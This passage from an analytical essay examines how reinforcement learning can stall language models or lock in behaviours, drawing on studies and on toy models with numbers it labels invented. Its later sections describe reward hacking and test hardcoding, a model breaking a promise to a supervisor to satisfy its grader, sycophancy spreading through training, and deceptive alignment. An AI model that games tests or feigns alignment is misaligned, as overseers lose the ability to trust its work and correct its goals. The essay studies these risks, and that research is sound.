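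Chen and colleagues mention that the reward on some of these problems jumped during very long training, so the model could still learn them. But its performance on new problems fell, so it may have learned only by memorising the answers and losing other abilities. This is the closest their results come to a valley, because the loss on other problems could outweigh the gain.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that earn no reward for many updates and then go abruptly from unsolved to solved. The reward does not predict the jump, but failed attempts at problems the model later solved differed from those at problems it never solved, in that the model's uncertainty was concentrated early in the response. Flat reward followed by a jump is typical when the model has no successes to learn from, because the plateau ends as soon as it finds a solution that training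 can reinforce.

### New abilities from longer or guided training

Several results contradict the view that reinforcement learning can only sharpen what a model already does. Chakma and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues found that prolonged training let a model solve a wider set of problems than shorter runs did. If the models had been at strict peaks after the shorter runs, more of the same training should not have helped.

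Guidance on a few examples can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues first gave each model 256 attempts at every problem, to find those at the edge of its ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems, chose training problems of suitable difficulty, and then ran ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than in the original models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. GRPO without this guidance lowered it by 0.5 points.

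Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its original version, however many attempts each was given. These networks can evidently represent better policies that ordinary training on their own attempts had not found. A lack of successful attempts to learn from would explain this well, but the result does not by itself rule out a valley in the reward landscape.

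### A model that first needs better habits

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case of a language model getting stuck at a lower accuracy than another of similar size. The paper compares two models of about three billion parameters, both trained on the number game Countdown for 250 steps of PPO. Both began with low scores. Qwen-2.5-3B began writing longer and more accurate answers at around step 30 and reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B levelled off at about 30%.

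Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions containing these behaviors before starting reinforcement learning. With this preparation, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

Example solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the habits, so correct answers cannot explain the improvement. Longer responses cannot explain it either, because examples with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, as did examples with no reasoning. Further pretraining on mathematical text rich in the same habits also let Llama keep up with Qwen.

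Priming Llama with backtracking alone was enough for substantial improvement, which seems to suggest that the habits were merely rare, rather than harmful singly and useful together. Llama would be at the lower peak of a reciprocal square if backtracking wasted effort unless the model also checked its results, and checking was pointless unless the model could then change course.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because priming with backtracking alone could have moved Llama from the lower peak into the valley, and reinforcement learning could then have taken it to the higher peak by adding checking. Ruling this out would require knowing the reward right after priming, before reinforcement learning began.

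The experiment also omits one of the four combinations of backtracking and checking needed to test for reciprocal sign epistasis. Gandhi and colleagues primed models with backtracking alone, with backtracking plus one other habit, and with all four habits they studied, but never with checking alone. The simpler explanation is still that Llama showed few of these habits, and reinforcement learning can amplify only what appears in successful attempts.

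The other two habits, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, became less common during training when the model had learned all four, but each persisted when it had learned only that habit and backtracking. Their value may therefore depend on which other habits are present, which would be epistasis. A habit can also become rarer because another makes it unnecessary, so the decline does not show that either became harmful.

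### Remedies as tests

A remedy is informative if it removes one obstacle and leaves the others in place. The common remedies differ in this respect.

| Remedy | What it changes | Obstacles it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Keeps choices random | Plateaus and some shallow valleys |
| Optimistic update | Ignores below-average attempts | Some valleys |
| Hint | Makes success on a problem more likely | Missing successes |
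| Curriculum | The order of problems or rewards | Missing successes and plateaus |
| Supervised warm start | The starting policy | All three |

**Entropy bonuses.** In the two-unit program, an entropy bonus can remove a valley as well as a plateau. Let p and q again be the probabilities of switching the writer and the reader, and let the bonus have strength τ. Any stationary point then has p = q and satisfies

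3p − 1 = τ × ln(p / (1 − p))

Once τ exceeds about 0.32, the lower peak no longer exists and training ends with both probabilities above 99%. The bonus works because entirely random choices, with p = q = 1/2, are on the better peak's side of the saddle. If a change lowers the reward when made alone by more than it raises the reward when made with the other change, random choices are on the lower peak's side, and no bonus of this kind leads to the better peak.

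Adding randomness has produced only modest gains, so low randomness accounts for only part of the problem. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its outputs were as random as the original model's. Given many attempts, it then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the original. On six mathematics benchmarks, Li and Li found that three methods that preserve randomness averaged 38.1% to 38.5%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO and 40.1% for their own method.

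Adding randomness also does not favour right answers over wrong ones. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analysed training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own other attempts, without checking whether the answer is correct. A shared wrong answer is then a real peak, because an attempt that departs from it alone loses its reward. In their model with ten possible answers, a pull towards equal probabilities cannot prevent such a consensus if its strength is below 0.1 and always prevents it above 0.28, while between these values the outcome depends on the starting policy. They also proved that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep the correct answer among the samples but cannot overturn a wrong majority.

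In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed one line of a standard method for training teams of agents so that every negative advantage becomes zero. A failed attempt then no longer counts against the choices that led to it. They tested this on the climbing game, in which two learners choose independently, with 25 rounds per episode.

Two ordinary policy gradient methods earned 175 per episode, or 7 per round, which is the lower of the game's two strict peaks. A third earned 150. The optimistic method, which ignores failures, earned 275, or 11 per round, the best possible result. Two other methods that add exploration without ignoring failures also earned 175. These results suggest a valley between the two peaks, because ignoring failures helped and more exploration alone did not.

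The penalty game supports that reading. With a penalty of 25 or more for mismatched choices, the ordinary methods settled on the safe option and earned 50, while the optimistic method earned 250. With no penalty, every method earned 250. A valley still separated the safe option from the best options, but the learners started on the same side as the best options.

Optimism shrinks the basin of the lower peak but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the two-unit program, failures lower the average reward, so attempts that use miles throughout score above average and training still reinforces them. If p and q start equal and the gradient is exact, the policy reaches the better peak only if p and q start above the following values.

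| What training rewards | Starting probability needed |
|---|---|
| Average reward | 1/3 |
| Average reward, ignoring below-average attempts | 1/6 |
| The best of two attempts | 1/5 |
| The best of three attempts | Any above zero |

Rewarding the best of several attempts helps because a mismatched program doesn't lower the reward when another attempt in the group works. In *Order-Grad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the average of the best two attempts out of four. Pass@256 was 9.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO on one model and 2.2 points higher on another. The tasks were mathematics problems with a right answer, so this gain need not come from crossing valleys. It could also come from the extra weight that the objective gives to rare successes.

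Optimistic methods have a weakness when rewards are partly random, because they treat a lucky result as proof of a good choice. Zhao and colleagues tested only tasks without misleading random rewards.

If a model finds a solution with probability π, it needs 1/π attempts on average to find it once. A hint can raise π without changing the reward for any answer, so it is a good way to test whether training stalls because the model rarely succeeds. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the model the name of a technique, such as "generating functions", on some attempts, then trained it to solve problems without the hint. The hints came from a small model that did not have to solve the problem itself.

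After ordinary GRPO, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4% accuracy with 8 attempts per problem, 47.0% with 16 and 48.7% with 32. With hints, it reached 48.9% with only 8 attempts. A lack of successful attempts therefore seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. But ordinary training with 64 attempts reached only 45.1%, so more attempts do not always help. Hints chosen at random did better than those ranked as most helpful, which suggests that variety mattered more than the quality of any single hint.

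Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, used a stronger hint. They gave the model the correct answer and asked it to produce the reasoning, then trained it to reason the same way without seeing the answer. After ten hours of training on chemistry questions, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 82.9%, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. The method also kept improving on difficult logic tasks where other methods failed. Shi and colleagues describe a model that samples no valid solution as being at a local optimum, but this is a different obstacle from a strict peak, because the reward around the model is flat rather than falling.

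Reformulating a problem can have the same effect as a hint. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that reformulating hard problems during training made as many as 18.9% of them solvable, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

**Curricula.** Changing the order of rewards can show whether a stall depends on where training starts. In experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, a model decides whether a statement follows from given rules. One verdict earns a fixed amount b without valid evidence. The other earns a larger amount r, but only if a checker accepts the evidence. If the checker accepts a share m of it, the second verdict pays on average only when

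m × r > b

As with the program written from start to finish, training discourages the model from offering evidence while m is too low, but the model improves its evidence only by continuing to offer it.

Three runs started with m × r at 92% of b. On statements where the second verdict was correct, the share of cases where the model gave that verdict fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered to between 20% and 47% after 160 steps. When the researchers first trained the same model with generous payoffs and then cut them to the same level, the share stayed at 67% or more. The result depended on the starting policy, but the partial recovery suggests that the low point was not a strict peak.

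A control confirms the role of learning. It rewarded the second verdict at random instead of checking the evidence, with the same average reward at the start, so better evidence earned nothing extra. On an easier version of the task, with m × r at 95% of b, all four runs with the checker fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four control runs collapsed. The obstacle was therefore a plateau that grew during training, and the checker let the model escape it by improving its evidence before the model stopped offering any.

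**Supervised warm starts.** Fine-tuning on examples is the least informative test of why a model is stuck, because it can move the model past a valley, move it off a plateau or supply successes that it never sampled. The success of priming in Llama therefore does not identify what held the model back. A failure can be more informative. Fine-tuning on correct solutions did not close the gap for the problems that Chen and colleagues studied, which is evidence against missing successes as the cause there.

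### A proposed four-cell test

Reward curves and remedies give only indirect evidence about valleys. The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment. It would measure a valley directly by applying the biologists' four combinations to two behaviours of a language model, such as backtracking and checking.

One would fine-tune four sets of copies of the same model on examples that show only backtracking, only checking, both or neither. The examples should match in length, number, topic and correctness. The "neither" copies need fine-tuning too, so that all four sets share its side effects. One would then count how often each model shows each behaviour, because training on backtracking may also make a model check more.

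The next step is to measure the mean reward in each cell on the same new problems, before any reinforcement learning. Sorting the ordinary model's attempts by behaviour would take less work but would be misleading, since a model may backtrack mainly when a problem is hard. Backtracking would then appear harmful even if it helped.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the four cells gave these rewards.

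| | No checking | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 30% | 28% |
| Backtracking | 26% | 38% |

Backtracking lowers the score by 4 points without checking and raises it by 10 points with checking. Checking lowers the score by 2 points without backtracking and raises it by 12 points with backtracking. The sign of each behavior's effect depends on whether the other is present, so this is reciprocal sign epistasis, with ε equal to 14 points.

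If one behaviour helped alone and adding the other helped further, training would have an uphill route, and the stall would need a different explanation. If neither had a measurable effect alone but both together helped, the model would face a plateau. If both helped separately but the original model almost never showed either, the likely obstacle would be too few samples of them to learn from.

The signs are meaningful only if the differences exceed the error. With n independent attempts per cell and a success rate s, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about

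√(2s(1 − s) / n)

At a success rate of 30%, each cell needs about 1,900 attempts for a 3-point difference to equal two standard errors. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the error bars should come from comparing the cells problem by problem and resampling the problems. Each cell also needs several separately fine-tuned copies of the model, because chance differences between fine-tuning runs could be larger than the effect. A claim of reciprocal sign epistasis requires all four effects to have the right sign. If each must pass its own test at the 5% level, the chance of a false claim is at most about 5%.

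The cells can also be used to predict the effect of reinforcement learning. With the invented numbers, suppose the original model checks only after it has backtracked. Backtracking then helps on average only if the model also checks in more than a third of the attempts where it backtracks, since 26 + 12/3 = 30. If it checks less often than that, training from the original model should make backtracking rarer at first. If backtracking became more common instead, the induced behaviours would probably differ from those the model produces by itself.

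Even a clear reciprocal square would show only that the direct route passes through a valley. A third behaviour, such as writing down intermediate results, might make backtracking useful by itself and open a way round the valley, as the unit label did for the program. Testing this would require measuring the four cells again with that behaviour present.

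## Whether training can be held at an unwanted behaviour

When a model has learned to cheat on its tasks, more training with the same reward may not remove the habit. A valley of lower reward between cheating and honest work can keep the model cheating even though honest work would earn more. Such a valley requires reciprocal sign epistasis. Without it, a model can still keep cheating because cheating earns the most, or keep a bad motive because a good one would earn exactly the same.

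### A coding model that exploits weak tests

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely hardcode test cases, writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four games with built-in loopholes and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes. To find out whether a valley of lower reward keeps such a habit in place, we would also need to know how much reward the model would get without it.

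The scores below are invented. They show what a valley would look like for a coding model.

| | Without the harder honest method | With the harder honest method |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits weak tests | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Does not exploit them | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If a model stops exploiting the tests without learning the harder method, its reward falls from 0.90 to 0.50. If it learns the harder method but keeps exploiting the tests, its reward falls only to 0.88, perhaps because the longer programs sometimes run out of time. Each change alone lowers the reward, but making both raises it to the full 1.00, so this is reciprocal sign epistasis, with ε = 0.52.

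Honest work scores highest in this example, so a trap would mean that training preserves the cheating despite its lower reward. For a factored policy, avoiding the exploit raises expected reward only if the model uses the harder method in more than 77% of attempts, and using the harder method raises it only if the model avoids the exploit in more than 4%. If a model starts below both thresholds, training moves it towards exploiting every time and keeps it there.

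A single language model has more freedom, because it can reserve the harder method for honest attempts, those in which it does not exploit the tests. If it uses the method in a share m of its honest attempts, honest attempts earn 0.5 + 0.5m on average, which is more than exploiting earns once m passes 80%. Until then, training makes honest attempts rarer, although the model still learns the method from those that remain. If honest attempts are rare to begin with, exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy makes them about 2 times rarer before they recover when m starts at 50%, 50 times rarer when it starts at 20%, and 4,300 times rarer when it starts at 10%. The model that starts at 10% would look trapped during a very long plateau, but it would eventually recover.

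The valley is much shallower on one side, so a bonus of 0.03 for using the harder method would open an uphill route, from 0.90 to 0.91 and then to 1.03. A penalty for exploiting would have to exceed 0.40 before a model that doesn't use the method gained by stopping. To give the bonus, the developer would have to recognise the method but would not have to detect the exploiting.

### When cheating earns the most

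In 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a toy model in which the unwanted behaviour is the highest peak. A softmax policy chooses between failing, working faithfully and hacking the reward. Failing earns nothing, while hacking always works and earns 1. Faithful work earns 0.8 on average because the model can complete only 80% of tasks that way.

If the policy starts with equal chances of faithful work and hacking, it learns to hack. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to work faithfully, much as the policy in Mei and colleagues' experiment first settled on its second-best option. It then drifts towards hacking, because hacking still earns 0.2 more. With exact gradients the policy always reaches the highest reward eventually, so making hacking rare at the start only delays it.

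The length of the delay follows from the softmax formula. Once failures are negligible, the probability h of hacking grows at the rate

0.4 × h²(1 − h)²

With a learning rate of 0.1, that gives approximately these numbers of updates before the policy hacks half the time.

| Hacking probability once failures are negligible | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 330 | 110 |
| 1% | 2,700 | 230 |
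| 0.1% | 25,000 | 350 |

When hacking is made ten times rarer, it takes roughly ten times as many updates to take hold under the ordinary gradient, but only about 120 more under the natural gradient. Methods that help a policy leave a plateau therefore also shorten the delay that protects against hacking.

Real training uses samples rather than exact gradients, which can make the outcome better or worse. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some runs sampled hacking early and then learned it, even from starting points that had looked safe with exact gradients over the same number of updates. But the model may also never try the hack. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point to motives, since exploration also determines which motives are ever tested against the reward.

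In this model, moving any probability from faithful work to hacking raises the expected reward, so there is no valley between them. More training pressure therefore makes the outcome worse, and the only lasting remedy is to change the reward. A valley could protect good behaviour for longer. Suppose a hack requires both finding the grading script and forging a result in the right format, and doing either alone wastes time and lowers the score. For a factored policy, honest work would then be a strict peak, though a lower one than hacking. Developers would probably be unwise to rely on this, because a capable model can make the second step depend on the first.

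### When two behaviours earn the same

Geodesic also considers two behaviours, A and B, that earn the same reward r, while a third earns less. Under exact gradient ascent the log of their ratio changes at the rate

(w_A − w_B)(r − R)

where w_A and w_B are their probabilities and R is the average reward. As long as the policy sometimes picks the worse option, R is below r. So if A starts out likelier than B, its lead keeps growing.

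The effect can be large. Suppose a policy trained with the ordinary softmax gradient fails in 90% of attempts, succeeds by method A in 6% and succeeds by method B in 4%, and both methods earn the same reward. When failures have fallen to 1%, A makes up about 92% of successes, up from 60%. The natural gradient would have kept the split at 60 to 40, because it raises both probabilities by the same factor. A's growing share therefore comes from the ordinary softmax gradient, not from selection in general.

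Whether training can get stuck at an unwanted behaviour matters for safety because a reward usually depends on what a model does and not on why. A model may complete a coding task to help the user or to score well, and it earns the same reward either way. Geodesic modelled this with an aligned and a misaligned pattern of reasoning that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in new situations. Barzdukas and colleagues produced similar dynamics in language models they had fine-tuned to contain such a mixture, though Geodesic cautions that these cases were artificial.

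Reward is flat between two such behaviours, so the one with even slightly higher reward would eventually replace the other, although this could take a very long time if it had become rare.

Sampling alone can also send identical models in different directions. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a two-billion-parameter model 60 times from the same starting point, with the prompts in the same order. The runs produced very different personas, from a Communist Party loyalist to a model that wrote hyphenated nonsense. But the model chose its own rewards in this toy project, so each run in effect had its own reward landscape. The spread is therefore evidence that early chance events matter, but it doesn't show that valleys separate the results.

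### Traits that spread by correlation

Training can also spread a behaviour that the reward ignores, if answers that show it tend to earn more for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to track how selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

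ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The covariance measures whether the update favoured answers with more of the trait. The last term measures how much a given answer's trait score changes, and it is zero for traits that one can read directly from the text.

For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other answers by 0.95. The covariance is 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. The equation gives the same result whether the update rewarded flattery itself or something that happened to accompany it. The same effect occurs in animal breeding. Dmitry Belyaev selected foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

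Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. During training, they varied how often the suggestion was right. They then measured how readily wrong suggestions changed the model's answers.

| Suggestions correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
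|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each case |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The sum of the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.016, averaged over the three runs in each condition. In a second test, on features inside a two-billion-parameter model, the predicted and measured changes at each step correlated at 0.98. There, the researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that a given answer's feature scores could not change.

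Because the Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, this close agreement mainly confirms that one can estimate those terms well from samples. Calculating ω also requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore present the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

The run in which half the suggestions were right may be the closest real counterpart to the invented coding model. Copying them would score about 50%, but models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly in the same number of updates (100). So one of the three runs ended at a behaviour that scored far below one the model could have learned.

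That still does not establish a valley, because a plateau or too short a run would also explain the result. A plateau could arise because GRPO gets no signal from a question when all eight attempts copy the same suggestion. Training for longer, or applying the four-cell test to copying and calculating, could separate these explanations.

### Selection for reward-seeking

A model can approach almost any training task by working out what its grader rewards and acting on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing a model's beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded some behaviour and another authority, such as users or the developer's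 leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. A reward-seeking model should follow the grader in both cases.

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

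| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The influence of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly chose the grader's preferred style on neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more responsive to preferences in general.

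The method also passed two checks. It mostly identified the right authority in models that the researchers had trained to please a particular one. The average shift it measured towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points after a 120-billion-parameter model was trained to hack rewards.

The rise during training may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so it is unclear why the results differ.

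Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) aims to explain such differences. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

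If developers divide 10,000 updates evenly among 100 environments, a habit that works in only one environment can gain from 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can gain from all 10,000. This argument depends on how well each strategy carries over from one environment to another. A general strategy need not be worrying, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove once a model has it. A model that correctly predicts the grader gets as much reward as one that shares the developers' aims, so the reward does not push training to replace one with the other. Adding new kinds of task does not help if the model predicts the grader there as well. This is the equal-reward case, with no valley. Where the grader makes mistakes, a reward-seeking model gets more reward than a well-intentioned one, and this resembles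 Geodesic's hacking example.

There is little direct evidence on whether training can be held at an unwanted behaviour. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* begins with the question of whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align. According to the list, the case for expecting resistance is strongest for models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

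### Whether the order of traits favours deception

That last possibility, called deceptive alignment, is that a model with its own goal behaves well in training so that training will not change the goal. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that training is likely to end in deceptive alignment because of the order in which models acquire their traits.

The argument starts with a model that has learned a rough substitute for the goal its developers intend. Training can then improve either the goal or the model's understanding of the world. Refining the goal soon adds little reward, because the substitute already works on most tasks. Better understanding keeps increasing reward, and eventually the model understands that it is in training. If it has a long-term goal by then, it has a reason to get as much reward as it can, whatever that goal is. Once the model acts on that reason,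 its reward no longer depends on its goal, so training stops correcting the goal.

Critics argue that a language model learns from text what following instructions and behaving ethically mean long before it has any lasting goals. In their view, training only has to direct the model towards concepts it already has. As long as the model is not yet deceptive, any task on which its goal leads to the wrong behaviour will help correct the goal.

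The critics add that long-term goals have no obvious way to arise. Training scores each task separately, so caring about the distant future distracts the model from its current task. It helps only if the model also understands its training and sees a reason to comply. In their view, that understanding contributes nothing to deception unless the model already has long-term goals, so the gradient should not point towards either trait.

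This reply amounts to a claim about epistasis, and invented scores can make it precise.

| | No long-term goal | Long-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does not understand its training | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Understands its training | 0.89 or 0.92 | 0.99 |

If understanding its own training, without having a long-term goal, lowers a model's score to 0.89, the two traits show reciprocal sign epistasis, and a valley keeps training away from deception. If it raises the score to 0.92, training can reach deception by an uphill route, adding understanding first and the long-term goal second. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether understanding its own training helps a model that has no long-term goals.

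In much of today's reinforcement learning, a model's beliefs about its grader probably raise its reward whenever they are correct. The late o3 checkpoint acted on such beliefs. This weakens the idea of a protective valley, but it also weakens the case that training would go on to add a long-term goal. A model that understands its grader and aims only for a high score can already earn 0.99, so adding a long-term goal would bring no further reward. The outcome would then depend on which motive developed first.

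A model would not necessarily have to cross a valley to stop being deceptive either. If it already earns full reward, training could in principle correct its goal first, without lowering the reward, and remove the pretence afterwards. But the reward does not push training to correct the goal. A valley would arise only if a better goal lowered the reward while the model was still pretending, just as learning the harder method lowered the coding model's reward while it was still exploiting its tests.

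No experiment has yet settled the order in which large models acquire these traits. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

### Which claims need a valley

The explanations make different predictions about what happens if developers keep training with the same reward.

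| Claim | What it requires | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| A model keeps exploiting tests although honest work would earn more | Reciprocal sign epistasis, choices made independently and a start on the wrong side | None at a strict peak |
| A model learns to hack because hacking earns the most | A faulty reward | More hacking |
| One of two motives takes over although both earn the same | Equal reward and a head start | The lead grows ever more slowly |
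| A trait spreads although the reward ignores it | Correlation with the answers that training reinforces | Continues while the correlation lasts |
| A deceptive model stays deceptive | Equal reward for sincere and deceptive good behaviour | Little or none |
| Training never reaches deception because neither ingredient pays alone | Reciprocal sign epistasis between the ingredients | None while the valley remains |

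Only two of these claims require reciprocal sign epistasis, and in one of them the valley helps the developers. When longer training leaves behaviour unchanged, a small change to the reward can help to distinguish a strict peak from a tie between two motives. In the invented coding example, a factored policy would stay stuck despite a penalty of 0.05 for exploiting the tests. If two behaviours were equally common and earned the same reward, the same penalty on one would soon make the other dominant.
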